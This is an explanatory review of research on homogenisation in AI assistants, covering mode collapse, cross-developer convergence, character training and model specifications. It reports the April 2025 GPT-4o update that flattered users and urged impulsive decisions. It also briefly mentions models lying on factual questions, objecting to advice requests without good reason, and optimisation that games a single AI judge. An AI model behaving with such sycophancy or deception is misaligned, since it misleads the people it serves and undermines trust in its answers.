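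When only correct responses are counted, the share of the loss in variety that remains differs greatly by task. It was 83% on prompts with precise formatting instructions, 57% to 64% on math, 38% on a set of basic Python problems, and less than 10% on HumanEval, another set of coding problems. The HumanEval figure is based on few correct answers, because the base model solved few of those problems. The result also depends on how variety is measured. On the basic Python problems, correct programs became much more alike in structure, with the average difference falling from 0.93 in the base model to 0.59 in Think.

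Losing variety among correct answers makes it less useful to sample many answers to a math problem and take the most common one, as developers often do. This method helps only if the mistakes differ from one answer to the next. On grade-school math, it raised the base model's accuracy by 24 percentage points and Think's by 0.4, though Think was already right 93% of the time and had less room to improve. On TruthfulQA, the most common answer was right less often than a single sampled answer, apparently because the models had converged on the misconceptions that the questions test.

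Shypula and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Diversity and Quality of LLM Generated Content*, counted variety only among responses that were good enough. By this measure, preference-trained models were more varied than base or fine-tuned ones, mainly because more of their responses passed. The measure suits a user who will discard bad answers anyway, but it doesn't show that the good answers are less alike.

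*Task-Dependent Evaluation of LLM Output Homogenization* (2025) counted only differences that matter for the task, and found that this variety held steady or rose during preference optimization of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. But that model had already been through post-training, so the experiment could not detect any variety lost during its original fine-tuning.

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024) argue in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* that an assistant may combine in one answer what a base model spreads over several. Asked whether to rent or buy a home, a base model might argue for renting in one response and for buying in another, while an assistant sets out both cases every time. The assistant's responses would be much more alike, but each reader would learn more. They found that this combining of answers, together with the removal of irrelevant and unhelpful text, largely explained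 the apparent loss of variety, and they saw little sign that useful information had disappeared.

Their argument works for questions with several views to report, but a single joke or story can't include all the alternatives. On story prompts, the base model's 16 responses amounted to about 6.9 distinct ones by the Vendi score, a measure of diversity, compared with about 2.6 for the finished Think and Instruct models. An AI judge preferred the assistants' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. The assistants are therefore the better choice for a single story, but they produce much the same few stories when asked for 16.

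## Are assistants from different developers becoming alike?

Assistants from different developers tend to give the same answers to open-ended questions, and in the few studies that include people, the assistants' answers are usually more alike than people's. Their answers have also become more similar in meaning since 2023, by one broad measure. But they increasingly differ in vocabulary, length and whether they begin and end with stock phrases.

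### Do base models favor the same answers?

Typicality bias could make assistants from different developers more alike only if their base models tend to give the same responses, because sharpening makes each model's most likely responses even more likely. Suppose a base model asked for a metaphor about time produces a river 50% of the time, a thief 30% and a weaver 20%. If a second developer's base model has the same probabilities, the two produce the same image 38% of the time, or 64% after sharpening with an exponent of 3. If the second model's probabilities for the river and the thief are swapped, the two match 34% of the time before sharpening and 27% after.

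*Is Convergence Inevitable?* (Fortier, Chen and West, 2026) looked for such favorites in three base models: Meta's Llama 3.1, the Allen Institute's Olmo 3 and Alibaba's Qwen3. Each model completed 100 metaphors on each of five topics, after an assistant-style opening ("Sure! Happy to help"). The table shows each model's most common image and how often it appeared.

| Topic | Llama 3.1 | Olmo 3 | Qwen3 |
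|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

All three models had the same favorite metaphor for doubt, and they also shared one for language. They split on time and shared no favorite for nostalgia. Their favorites for hope differed, but all were sources of light. These favorites also depend on the prompt. The answers varied more when the prompt left out the assistant's greeting, and they shifted toward mist, seeds and fog when Fortier and colleagues included nature metaphors as examples.

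*The One-Word Census* (Parikh, 2026) tested agreement on many more questions. It put 96 requests such as "Name a tree. Reply with one word only" to 105 assistants from more than 20 developers, eight times each. Parikh then took the assistants' six or so most popular answers to each request and checked which one several open base models gave the highest probability. The base models ranked the assistants' overall favorite first in 56% to 68% of the categories, compared with 17% by chance. The argument that raters' preferences lead to a common style requires base models to share many favorites. They do, but their top answer differs from the assistants' in a third or more of the categories.

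Word counts predict these favorites poorly. The assistants' top answer was also the word most common in general use, among all the answers they gave, in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" is a more common word than "carrot", but when the assistants were asked for a vegetable, 92% of the answers were "carrot". Sharpening depends on the probability a base model gives the word as an answer. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) compares base models' word probabilities with the frequency of short word sequences, and reports that different models go through consistent phases during training. Some agreement between base models is therefore unsurprising, though models with similar training histories could still prefer different metaphors.

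Assistants can also agree on an answer that a base model hardly ever gives. When Parikh asked them to pick a word, 46% of all answers were "serendipity". The base version of Olmo 3.1, a 32-billion-parameter model, never gave it in 199 valid answers. After supervised fine-tuning it was the model's most common answer, at 14%, but its share fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after reinforcement learning. Preference data therefore can't explain how this model acquired the word. In the fine-tuning examples for software tools, a made-up random-word tool returns "serendipity" more often than any other word, which may have contributed.

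A few training examples can strengthen a metaphor a model already favors more easily than they can teach it a new one. Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on about 1,000 examples, including one added metaphor per topic. When the added metaphor used the model's favorite image, that image appeared in 48% to 92% of its answers. When it used a food, such as time as a sandwich, the model didn't learn it from one example but did from five to seven copies.

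### The Artificial Hivemind and its critics

The best-known evidence that different assistants are alike comes from *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025). The researchers collected open-ended requests that people had sent to chatbots and gave 100 of them to more than 70 models, 25 of which are in the main analysis. Each model answered each request 50 times. The researchers then measured how similar the responses' embeddings were, on a scale where 1 means identical.

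The average similarity between responses from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, while responses to unrelated requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, from companies in different countries, shared several phrases in their descriptions of a line of iPhone cases. Jiang and colleagues also picked the 50 most similar responses to each request. These came from about eight models on average, but they would all have come from one model if every model had its own distinct answers.

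Their main example was a request for a metaphor about time. The responses of 25 models seemed to form two clusters on a two-dimensional plot, a large one comparing time to a river and a smaller one comparing it to a weaver.

Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, repeated the request with 15 models from Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and used a language model to label the metaphors in each of the 750 responses. Of the responses, 80.5% compared time to a river. The next most common metaphors were a sculptor (18.4%), a pickpocket (16.4%) and a weaver (13.6%), and many others appeared less often. Some responses listed several metaphors, so the shares add up to more than 100%. Among responses that gave only one, 85.1% used the river.

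Schaeffer and colleagues found the same pattern in the original data that Jiang's group shared with them, which covered 43 models. The river appeared in 90.2% of responses, a thief in 4.5% and weaving in 3.3%. The current text of *Artificial Hivemind* describes the clusters more cautiously, as "two visually prominent regions" of the plot. But one dominant answer is stronger evidence that developers' assistants agree than two clusters would be. Schaeffer's group doesn't dispute that the answers are concentrated, but points out that time was among the least varied of the 12 topics they tried.

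The river's dominance is also hard to explain by sharpening alone. Two of the three base models that Fortier's group tested favored the thief, so sharpening should have produced a good number of assistants that favor it too. The prompts and models were different, so this is only suggestive, but post-training seems to have steered some models toward an image that their base versions didn't favor.

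The similarity scores are weaker evidence of convergence than they first appear. Two responses to the same request share a topic, a language and usually a length, so their embeddings are similar even when their ideas differ. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore measured the similarity between responses that answered the same request with different ideas, such as a river metaphor and a thief metaphor. The median was 0.70 when a language model sorted the ideas and 0.72 when a clustering algorithm did. Between 20% and 32% of these pairs passed 0.8, the level that the original paper treated as a sign of convergence. Two models with an average similarity of 0.71 are thus no closer than two responses with different ideas, while two models at 0.82 are somewhat closer.

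Part of the effect survives this stricter comparison. In *Artificial Hivemind*, 61.2% of response pairs scored above 0.8 for similarity, two to three times the rate for pairs with different ideas. But both responses in each pair came from the same model, so the figure is evidence of mode collapse within models and doesn't show how much different developers' assistants have in common. The finding that the 50 most similar responses came from eight models is also ambiguous. Schaeffer and colleagues calculate that about 22 models would be represented if their answers were indistinguishable, so the actual count lies between complete separation and complete mixing.

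### Do models agree more than people do?

People have also compared time to a river since antiquity, so assistants may agree partly because the people whose writing they learned from agree. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human metaphors for comparison but dropped the results because they suspected that AI had written most of them.

Parikh avoided that problem by using an older survey in which American students listed examples of everyday categories. In 18 of the 20 categories that the survey shares with the census, the assistants' answers were more concentrated than the students' first answers. On average, the most popular answer made up 69% of the assistants' responses and 36% of the students'. Oak made up 95% of the assistants' answers for trees, compared with 31% of the students'. Orange was the first fruit named by 14% of the students but appeared in only 3 of 828 answers from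 assistants.

The assistants also share a second choice. When an assistant didn't name ketchup as a condiment, it named mustard 91% of the time. The one-word format doesn't seem to produce this agreement, because "oak" was just as dominant when Parikh let the assistants answer at any length. The students, however, were a narrow group from around 2004, and listing examples in a survey isn't quite the same task as giving one.

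Two studies of other tasks had similar results. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (2026) compared which sentences of a document people and models considered most important. On a typical document, where each picked 14 sentences, two readers had about 4.1 in common and two models about 8.7. Those two models appear to be GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5, whose agreement was higher than that of 93% of the pairs in the study. Beyond the overlap expected from sentence position and length, the median pair of models shared about 1.3 sentences and a pair of readers about 0.6. The smallest models agreed no more than people did.

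In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), 12 models and 25 physicians made decisions on 50 medical cases. Pairs of models agreed on 60% to 92% of the cases, and pairs of physicians agreed on 38% to 82%. According to the paper, models that reach the same decisions can still weigh values such as patient autonomy differently.

How much of this agreement is excessive depends on how often independent models would be expected to agree. If two models each answer 90% of yes-or-no questions correctly and make their mistakes independently, they agree 82% of the time. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) shows that the estimated excess can almost disappear when researchers change this baseline or the set of models and questions. For open-ended requests, which have no single correct answer, human answers are a more useful baseline.

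### Three years of releases

Patel, Crossman and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?*, examined whether the similarity is growing. They tested 68 models that 12 developers released between March 2023 and July 2026. The prompts came from the Alternate Uses Task, a creativity test that asks for unusual uses of an everyday object, and from the 100 open-ended requests in *Artificial Hivemind*. They grouped the models into nine successive periods and compared only models from different developers within the same period.

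On the creativity test, the average distance between models, defined as one minus the similarity of their embeddings, fell from about 0.50 to below 0.40. On the open-ended requests, it fell only from about 0.34 to just above 0.32. To check that developers with many releases were not driving the trend, Patel and colleagues repeated the analysis 1,000 times with one randomly chosen model per developer in each period, and the distance declined every time.

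An average distance of this kind mixes cross-model similarity with mode collapse, however. For embeddings scaled to the same length, the average distance between responses from models A and B splits exactly into two parts:

$$D_{AB} = \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert c_A - c_B \rVert^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}(D_A + D_B)$$

Here *c<sub>A</sub>* and *c<sub>B</sub>* are the averages of each model's embeddings for a prompt, and *D<sub>A</sub>* and *D<sub>B</sub>* are the average distances between two responses from the same model. If each model's responses become less varied, *D<sub>AB</sub>* falls even when *c<sub>A</sub>* and *c<sub>B</sub>* stay as far apart as before. Patel and colleagues collected only one response per model to each prompt, so their data can't separate the distance between the averages from the variation within each model.

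The census does not use embeddings, and its trends differ by developer. Parikh measured, in bits, how surprising each assistant's answers were given the other assistants' answers. Each extra bit means that the answers were half as probable on average. GPT models became more conventional, from 2.06 bits for GPT-3.5 to 1.24 for GPT-6.1 Sol, and so did Gemini, Grok and Qwen. Claude did too until Opus 4.5, which scored 1.00, the lowest of all 105 models. Some later Claude models moved away from the consensus, such as Fable 5 (1.76) and Sonnet 5.5 (1.98), while others, such as Fable 5.1 (1.30), stayed closer to it. After separating small models from large ones, Parikh found no statistically clear trend across the six major developers together.

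Post-training can change a model's score considerably. DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 3.23 and an earlier version, V3-0324, scored 1.61, although both descend from the same base model. Most of the difference came from V3.2 sampling a wider range of answers, and the gap shrank when Parikh made both models give their most probable answer. Scores also depend on how people run a model. For 25 models whose step-by-step reasoning users can switch off, the average score was 1.54 with the default settings and 2.10 with reasoning off, so reasoning made the answers more conventional.

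### Closer in meaning, further apart in manner

The broadest comparison so far, *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026), uses 25 measures of meaning, vocabulary, grammar, layout and style. Embeddings alone only roughly capture the similarities that readers notice. Eight people rated 90 pairs of responses for similarity, first overall and then separately for meaning and form. Embedding similarity had a correlation of 0.42 with the meaning ratings and no significant relation to the form ratings. A measure that matched the responses sentence by sentence had a higher correlation with the meaning ratings, at 0.61. Both meaning and form affected the overall ratings, though meaning counted for more.

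Embedding similarity can be misleading. For example, two models' explanations of what a linear graph is had an embedding similarity of 0.85, even though their definitions contradicted each other and one explanation was several times longer. The raters gave the pair 3 out of 5 for similar meaning and 1 out of 5 for similar form.

Qiu and colleagues then compared 18 models on 279 open-ended requests, with at least 30 responses per model to each. For every measure, they calculated a normalized similarity:

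$$N = \frac{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{between}}}{D_{\text{random}} - D_{\text{within}}}$$

*D*<sub>within</sub> is the average distance between two responses from the same model, *D*<sub>between</sub> is the distance between responses from different models, and *D*<sub>random</sub> is the distance between responses drawn at random from all models and requests. *N* is 1 when responses from two models are as alike as two responses from one model, and 0 when they are no more alike than randomly drawn responses.

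They also followed 15 of the 18 models over time. These are open-weight models, which anyone can download, with one release per year from 2024 to 2026 from each of five families (Gemma, Qwen, Olmo, GLM and Granite). The table shows the normalized similarity of all 18 models and how the distance between the 15 changed over time.

| Feature | Normalized similarity | Change in distance, 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
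| Overall meaning (embeddings) | 0.91 | −10.0% |
| Meaning, sentence by sentence | 0.81 | +9.6% |
| Use of lists | 0.70 | −39.8% |
| How common the words are | 0.63 | +32.5% |
| Number of paragraphs for the length | 0.54 | −22.3% |
| Length | 0.43 | +31.5% |
| Shared word sequences | 0.34 | +1.2% |
| Richness of vocabulary | 0.33 | +78.0% |
| Stock opening | 0.12 | +85.1% |
| Stock closing | 0.10 | +169.0% |

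Different models' responses became more alike in overall meaning and in their use of lists and paragraphs, but less alike on most other measures. The distance between models changed significantly on 21 of the 25 measures and grew on 14 of those. The distance between responses from the same model changed significantly on 22 measures and shrank on 17 of those. Individual models are therefore repeating themselves more, while different developers' models are in many ways becoming easier to tell apart.

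This also casts some doubt on the 10% fall in embedding distance. In the comparison of 18 models, the average distance was 0.101 within a model and 0.176 between models, so by the formula above, more than half of the distance between two models comes from the variation within each. The fall could come largely from models repeating themselves more, without their typical answers moving closer.

Qiu and colleagues recorded only whether a response begins with a phrase like "Great question!" or ends with an offer of more help, so two models that use different stock openings still count as alike. The growing distance means that developers now differ more in whether their assistants use such phrases at all. The low normalized scores exaggerate the contrast. These habits hardly depend on the request, so a random pair of responses differs about as much as a pair from two models answering the same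 request. In absolute terms, responses from two different models still matched on whether they used a stock opening about 68% of the time.

The models that Qiu and colleagues followed over time were mostly small, and their sizes varied from year to year. The other three models in the comparison of 18 were lightweight commercial models such as GPT-5.4 Nano. Larger assistants may have changed differently.

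These results make "one assistant style" a misleading phrase, because the responses are most alike in what they say and less alike in many elements of style, such as vocabulary, length, and how they begin and end. But models converged most in their use of lists, which was also the best predictor of whether people thought two responses looked alike. They diverged most in stock openings and closings, which had almost no relation to people's ratings. A reader could therefore reasonably feel that assistants are starting to look the same, even though most of the measured differences between them are growing.

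### What preference training adds

If raters' shared taste is making assistants alike, assistants should become more similar when they train on preference data. Qiu and colleagues checked this by comparing Olmo 3 and Tülu 3, which start from different base models, after each stage of post-training. The embedding distance between the two was 0.252 after supervised fine-tuning, 0.172 after DPO and 0.164 after reinforcement learning. The two also became more similar in sentence-by-sentence meaning and shared more word sequences.

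By the end of training, the two models had become more alike in how heavily they used lists but less alike in their use of headers, stock openings and stock closings. Their vocabularies diverged during DPO and then partly converged again.

The drop of about a third in embedding distance during DPO is the most direct evidence that preference training makes different models alike, but this evidence is limited for two reasons. First, DPO also makes each model's own answers less varied, as Karouzos and colleagues found for Olmo 3, and that alone would reduce the distance. Second, the Allen Institute for AI developed both models, so they probably share some preference data and methods. Two companies that collect ratings separately might not converge in the same way.

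Most of the movement toward other developers' assistants may come before preference training. Parikh ran the one-word requests on open models after each training stage and found that supervised fine-tuning moved them furthest toward the popular answers. The larger Olmo model gave the most popular answer 23% of the time as a base model, 54% after fine-tuning and about 57% at the end of training. Part of that jump comes from the model learning to answer questions at all. In the 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3, DPO and reinforcement learning moved the answers slightly away from the consensus. One-word answers don't measure tone or layout, so these results can be compatible with the convergence in meaning that Qiu's group measured in longer responses.

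### Other reasons for the similarity

Developers can end up with similar assistants without any bias toward familiar text. Jiang and colleagues propose shared sources of data or training on text from another company's model, which Branwen also suggests. Synthetic data fits the early timing in the census well, because developers use it heavily in supervised fine-tuning. Companies may also buy ratings from the same firms, in which case the raters' idiosyncrasies, as well as the tastes most people share, would affect several assistants. Similar rater guidelines would have a comparable effect and might explain why layout is converging but vocabulary is not. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell from their data whether the cause is models learning from one another, shared data or common training techniques.

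Rare answers could help tell these causes apart. Typicality bias should make models agree on answers that are common in their base models, whereas a model that learned from another should also pick up some of its unusual answers. Parikh found such traces within model families. For 56 of 93 models, the model with the most similar unusual answers came from the same family, compared with about 43 expected from the models' general tendency to avoid popular answers. The same method could be used to look for traces between companies, but it would need many more than the 96 questions Parikh used, because no single pair of models shared more rare answers than chance could explain.

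## Can a developer's design goals override the pull?

Developers can override raters' taste and train an assistant into an unusual style. Researchers have done this with small models through preference optimization, the same step thought to push assistants toward the common style. But a design goal affects an assistant only if the developer builds it into the reward or the training data, and few goals are specific enough to determine details such as which coffee joke the assistant tells.

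### What an unusual style costs

In the formula for preference optimization, a developer's goal is one more part of the reward. Suppose the developer adds a bonus *b* to every response in the style it wants. The bonus competes with the typicality term and with the KL penalty. For a rare answer to become as likely as an equally good common one, the bonus has to be

$$b = (\alpha + \beta) \log \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{common})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(\text{rare})}$$

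In the earlier example, the starting model gave four equally good answers with probabilities 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and α was 0.5. The table shows the bonus the rarest answer needs at two penalty strengths, with and without the bias.

| Goal for the rarest answer | β | Bonus with the bias | Bonus without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| As likely as the most common answer | 0.25 | 1.04 | 0.35 |
| 90% of all answers | 0.25 | 1.70 | 1.10 |
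| As likely as the most common answer | 0.02 | 0.72 | 0.03 |
| 90% of all answers | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.09 |

The bias works against the unusual answer, but a large enough bonus always outweighs it. With a weak penalty, a small increase in the bonus can reverse the result. At a β of 0.02, a bonus of 0.6 leaves the rarest answer about 1/420 as likely as the most common one, while a bonus of 0.76 makes it the model's usual answer. The amplification that turns a slight typicality bias into a strong habit does the same for a design preference once that preference is larger than the bias. A developer whose bonus is slightly too small might conclude that the style can't be trained at all.

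A style covers many possible responses, and the bias measured in HelpSteer suggests that a modest reward bonus could make a less typical style common. In that dataset, raters' odds of preferring a response fell by a factor of 1.42 when it was one standard deviation less typical than its rival, which is a loss of 0.35 in reward. If responses in the desired style are that much less typical, the bonus must make up for this loss. If the starting model also uses the style only 1% of the time, the penalty for departing from that model adds 0.09 to the bonus needed at a β of 0.02. The total of 0.44, equivalent to a 61% to 39% preference among raters, would make the style as common as the usual one. This is a rough estimate, since it assumes that responses within each style are equally typical and equally good.

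Developers can also reduce the bonus a style needs by fine-tuning the model on examples of it before preference optimization. The KL penalty then discourages drift away from that style. In the four-answer example with β at 0.25, the rarest answer needs a bonus of 1.04 to end up as likely as the most common one. If fine-tuning had already made the two equally likely, the bonus needed would fall to 0.69. If fine-tuning had made the rarest answer 16 times as likely as the most common, the two would end up equally likely after preference optimization without any bonus.

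A bonus for meeting a design goal changes the relative scores of two answers only if they earn different bonuses. If a developer rewards humor and every coffee joke earns the same bonus, the most familiar joke, such as the one about coffee getting mugged, keeps its whole advantage. The assistant could become much funnier overall and still tell that joke.

### Training a character on purpose

Character training is post-training that shapes an assistant's manner and dispositions. Anthropic aims to give Claude traits such as curiosity and open-mindedness but hasn't disclosed its full method. According to *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), the company builds on Constitutional AI, in which a language model criticizes and compares responses using written principles. These principles replace much of the raters' judgment used in ordinary RLHF.

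Maiya and colleagues published the first open version of character training. They wrote a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements for each of 11 personas, including sarcastic, poetic, nonchalant and over-apologetic ones. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, answered prompts in character, following a constitution, while the small model being trained answered the same prompts in its usual way. The researchers then trained the small model with DPO on pairs in which the in-character answer was always preferred. Finally, they had the small model write 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and fine-tuned it on those.

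The DPO pairs push against typicality bias. The losing answer is the small model's own output, so it's fairly likely for that model, while the winning answer comes from another model playing a role.

The new characters were hard to remove. Maiya and colleagues told the models to forget any role-play and answer naturally, then used a classifier to predict the persona from the response. Models that had only received the persona in their instructions often fell back into the generic helpful assistant. Character-trained models kept their persona best on average. In a second test, the original model gave an ordinary first answer and the trained model continued from it. The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it identifies every persona correctly, was 0.95 for Llama, 0.86 for Qwen and 0.95 for Gemma. After DPO alone, without the self-written material, the scores were 0.79, 0.66 and 0.84.

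Maiya and colleagues report that character training didn't harm general ability except in a persona they had designed to mislead people. Their benchmark results mostly support this, but Qwen's score on TruthfulQA fell from about 55% to below 48% with both of the benign personas they tested, while its score on a test of common-sense reasoning rose by more than ten points. The three models were also small, with at most 8 billion parameters, and AI judges did much of the assessment.

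Developers can train even quite arbitrary preferences into a model. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) gave gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, a constitution that favored particular cheeses and American companies. The original model rarely made those choices, and the character-trained versions almost always did. But the result can depend strongly on the model family. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) tried to make models more cautious with money. Gemma models changed little over the first few million tokens of training and then changed sharply, while Qwen improved early and leveled off. Training also made all four models prefer quicker rewards, which was not a goal.

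These experiments show that preference optimization can produce an uncommon style. They don't show how large the bonus must be when human ratings favor a more common style, because the training included no such ratings. Training on pairs in which one side always wins amounts to giving that side a very large bonus.

Character training can also make models more alike. Maiya and colleagues ranked about 150 traits for each of three models by offering the model pairs of traits, such as "pedantic" and "supportive", and recording which one it chose to adopt. The average correlation between the models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after all three were trained on a constitution for a loving assistant. If most companies want an assistant that is warm, curious and helpful, succeeding would give their assistants a common style even if raters had no bias.

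### Different companies, different priorities

Finished assistants from different developers differ in character. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) wrote more than 300,000 requests that force a choice between two values. In one, a user wants a paragraph promising the board that a move to cloud computing will definitely halve costs, with no caveats. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the requests, and an AI judge rated each answer from strongly opposing a value to strongly favoring it. At least two models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on more than 70,000.

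The models' priorities often differed by company. Claude models more often expressed ethical responsibility, Gemini emotional depth, and OpenAI's models efficiency. Models can differ in these values and still share a style, such as frequent use of bullet points. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues counted priorities only on requests where the models disagreed strongly, so the study doesn't show how alike the assistants are on ordinary requests. They list pre-training data, alignment data and the companies' written specifications as possible causes but don't separate their effects.

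A model specification is a document describing how a developer wants its models to behave. The same study measured how closely five OpenAI models followed OpenAI's specification. By majority vote, three AI judges passed all five models' answers on 76% of a random sample of the requests. On requests where the models disagreed most, all five passed only 18% of the time. Some of those failures come from the specification, because its principles conflict in places and the judges often interpreted it differently. Any two judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the answers.

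Developers also differ in how much of their own taste they impose on raters. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) compares the instructions in several early projects. OpenAI's researchers wrote that they were aligning InstructGPT to their own preferences. They answered raters' questions in a shared chat room and tended to turn away applicants who agreed with them less than 75% of the time. Anthropic's researchers, in a project published the same year as InstructGPT, mostly let raters decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant and did not select them for agreement.

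OpenAI's method gives a design goal more influence over the ratings, but it is less clear whether it reduces typicality bias, because the researchers may like familiar text as much as anyone. Coyne also points out that an instruction to reward "helpful, truthful, and harmless" answers leaves raters unsure whose standard to apply. When two answers are about equally good, raters could rarely use such an instruction to choose between them, and might choose the one that feels easier to read.

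Constitutional AI doesn't fully avoid the problem either. The developer chooses the principles, but as Coyne observes, the language model that applies them relies on what it learned from its training text. Because the AI judges favor predictable wording, they could reintroduce typicality bias.

### When approval won

A clear case of ratings overriding a stated goal is an update to GPT-4o that OpenAI released in ChatGPT in April 2025. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them toward impulsive decisions. OpenAI's published specification already discouraged this behavior, known as sycophancy.

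OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company trains its models on several reward signals at once, which cover things like correctness, safety, agreement with the specification and whether users like the answer. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

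OpenAI's checks before release didn't stop the update. Its standard evaluations looked good, and the users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but no test measured sycophancy specifically. OpenAI finished the rollout on a Friday, changed the model's instructions on Sunday night to limit the damage, and began restoring the old version on Monday.

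In the formula's terms, a bonus supported OpenAI's goal, but the update increased the opposing reward. The company's written opposition to sycophancy had no effect by itself. Once OpenAI recognized the problem, it reversed the update within days, so the pull's effect did not last long.

The episode is weak evidence for typicality bias. Users rewarded agreement and praise, which isn't the same as rewarding familiar wording, and OpenAI doesn't report whether the favored answers were more probable. The source of the ratings probably mattered too. In a study by Bharadwaj and colleagues, people comparing responses to other people's requests chose the flattering version only about half the time, whereas ChatGPT users who press thumbs-up are often judging answers about their own plans or feelings.

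Meta deliberately pursued votes with Llama 4. In April 2025 it entered an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick, tuned for conversation, in Chatbot Arena. This version gave long, chatty answers with many emojis, and it ranked second. Meta released a different version for download, which ranked far lower.

The votes that rewarded Meta's chattier model reflect a taste for length and enthusiasm more than for typical text. In earlier data from the site, winning answers were already longer than losing ones, and a base model is unlikely to assign the highest probability to strings of emojis. Meta also had a plainer version of the same model, so the votes didn't force it to adopt either style. It competed for votes with the chattier version and released the plainer one.

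### Whether a trained character lasts

Character training would matter less if later preference optimization erased its effects. Researchers published several related tests in 2026, but none trained a model to write in a distinctive style, then optimized it on ordinary human ratings and measured how much of the style remained.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* comes close in design, but for safety. The study (2026) trained models first for safety and then for helpfulness, and compared them with models that had only one kind of training. It measured how much of the first stage survived:

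$$\text{persistence} = \frac{S_{\text{both}} - S_{\text{helpful only}}}{S_{\text{safe only}} - S_{\text{helpful only}}}$$

Here *S* is a model's safety score. A value of 0 means the second stage completely undid the first, and 1 means it had no effect on safety. The gains largely persisted for every model and setting of β. Style might be more fragile, since raters compare style in every response but only some responses involve safety.

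The training method seems to affect how far a model drifts. *Objective Matters* (2026) fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on grade-school math problems with several methods and tracked unrelated traits such as narcissism. Most shifts were small. With longer training, the methods that tied the model to its starting distribution, including one with a KL penalty, drifted less than the others. This agrees with the earlier calculation, in which a stronger penalty protects the habits a model brings to the next stage, whether or not its developers wanted them.

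Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers can also weaken a character. *PerMix-RLVR* (2026) found that models trained this way performed more consistently across personas but could also play them less faithfully. The paper suggests that rewarding only the outcome favors a standardized way of solving problems. These rewards don't depend on human taste, so raters can't be responsible for all the flattening of character in today's assistants.

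Some gains disappear even during character training. In *It's Just a Small Weapon*, gpt-oss-20b lied less on a set of factual questions after the first two stages, which trained it on written material. After the final stage, reinforcement learning on the constitution, it lied nearly as often as the original model.

The order of training may help. *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice* (2026) trained models to give advice more the way people do, which includes challenging the person who asks. Imitation alone brought back the challenges, but the models also objected without good reason in 11.5% to 14.5% of cases, and their advice got worse. The best overall result came from first teaching the approach by imitating selected replies, then using reinforcement learning to improve the delivery. Starting with a form of DPO instead worked less well.

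Rewarding a persona is harder than rewarding quality, according to the same paper. Heavy optimization of replies produced large gains in one AI judge's scores, but a second judge's scores rose only 28% as much for persona and 56% as much for quality. A reward for character may therefore partly reflect one judge's quirks. A developer who relies on a single AI judge could think its model had gained an unusual style when the model had mostly learned to score well with that judge.

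A few researchers are trying to set the assistant's character before post-training. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) adds material about the assistant's persona to the pre-training data. The resulting models' values barely moved when the researchers removed the chat template, although their refusals of harmful requests broke down. The values carried over only when post-training attached the assistant to the persona from pre-training. If the approach also worked for style, it would change what is typical for the base model, but human raters would still find the style unfamiliar and mark it down for that.

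### What developers now ask for

Frontier developers in several countries have begun to publish model specifications, as Kembery, Lambert and colleagues (2026) report in *Emerging International Best Practices for AI Model Specs*. OpenAI's has become less specific about style. An earlier version, described in the company's *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, set a "warm, empathetic, and helpful" default manner and gave guidance on formatting.

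On October 29, 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, as described in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. Its models should stay faithful to what people intend, limit harm, be honest and open, support people in making their own choices, and act with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company retired most of the detailed style guidance and now wants style to adapt to what people prefer. It kept some firmer defaults. For example, GPT should approach questions objectively unless someone explicitly asks it to argue for a particular view, and it shouldn't infer such a request from what it thinks the person wants to hear. OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully match the document.

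The effect on variety depends on how OpenAI learns what people prefer. If GPT follows each user's stated wishes and past conversations, different users should get different styles. In the earlier calculation, a clear request works as a goal that distinguishes between answers. If OpenAI learns preferences mainly from ratings pooled across users, or if a user hasn't expressed any, the default style will reflect what raters favor, and the document now contains fewer rules that could counter that preference. OpenAI may still reward a particular style in training without publishing a rule about it.

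In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) thinks OpenAI was wrong to treat traits of character as stylistic preferences. The old version had whole sections headed "Love humanity" and "Be curious", and the new one drops or plays down both. He contrasts OpenAI's emphasis on rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for Claude, which emphasizes character and virtue.

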